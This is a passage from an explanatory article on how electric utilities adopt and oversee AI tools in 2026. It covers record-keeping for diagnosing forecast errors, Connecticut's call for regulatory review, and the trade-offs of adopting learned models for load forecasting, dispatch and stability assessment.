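T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, PJM and several large utilities among the initiative's founding members, along with Microsoft and NVIDIA, which have a commercial interest in wider use of AI. A readiness assessment done before deployment would still need repeating as the grid changes.

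### Practice in 2026

Many utilities may lack the records to investigate a wrong decision. One expert told Wilden of Utility Dive that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with regulators' decision to start by asking for basic inventories.

Missing records make distribution shift hard to diagnose because several causes can produce the same error. Suppose a forecast was 1,500 MW too high at noon. If the utility kept the weather forecast, the capacity figure and the model version, an engineer can rerun the model with the actual sunshine. If most of the error disappears, the weather forecast was at fault; otherwise, the model may be out of date. Without those records, the utility may retrain a model that was working properly. The log should also show any manual changes to the output, or an engineer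 may blame the model for a mistaken override.

In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator to review utilities' use of AI. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they want details of each system, its level of human oversight and the protocols that govern it. The attorney general said that utilities were known to use AI but that the extent of its use was not public. These details would help regulators see where models are in use, but they would also need regular error figures to tell whether the models are still accurate.

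### Slower adoption or older tools

The case for slower adoption is that utilities are still working out how to test, record and supervise these models, and a mistake in load shedding or stability assessment could cut off many customers before anyone understood what had gone wrong. Walter and colleagues suggest starting with small tools that help staff, such as a chatbot that searches PJM's manuals, because these bring some benefit for much less effort. Such tools also do little damage to the grid when they fail.

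ERCOT emphasises the drawbacks of waiting, arguing that traditional forecasting methods rely heavily on historical data and linear models, which fail to capture the patterns of a modern grid. The point about linear models is reasonable, since temperature rarely affects load linearly. But learned models rely on historical data too, and a neural network fitted to a grid with little solar will also go out of date. Replacing the old method helps with distribution shift only if the new one has better inputs or adapts faster.

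The case for quick adoption is stronger for load forecasting than for other uses. Operators have decades of experience with learned forecasts, they find out the size of each error within days or weeks, and reserves limit the harm. Keeping an old forecast without solar inputs also causes errors on every sunny or cloudy day.

Learned dispatch is less useful where a conventional solver already finishes in time. The choice is harder for stability assessment, because conventional simulation may be too slow to cover every case and may itself misrepresent rooftop solar. An operator could use a classifier to choose which cases to simulate first, but still rely on an updated simulation to decide whether the grid is safe.
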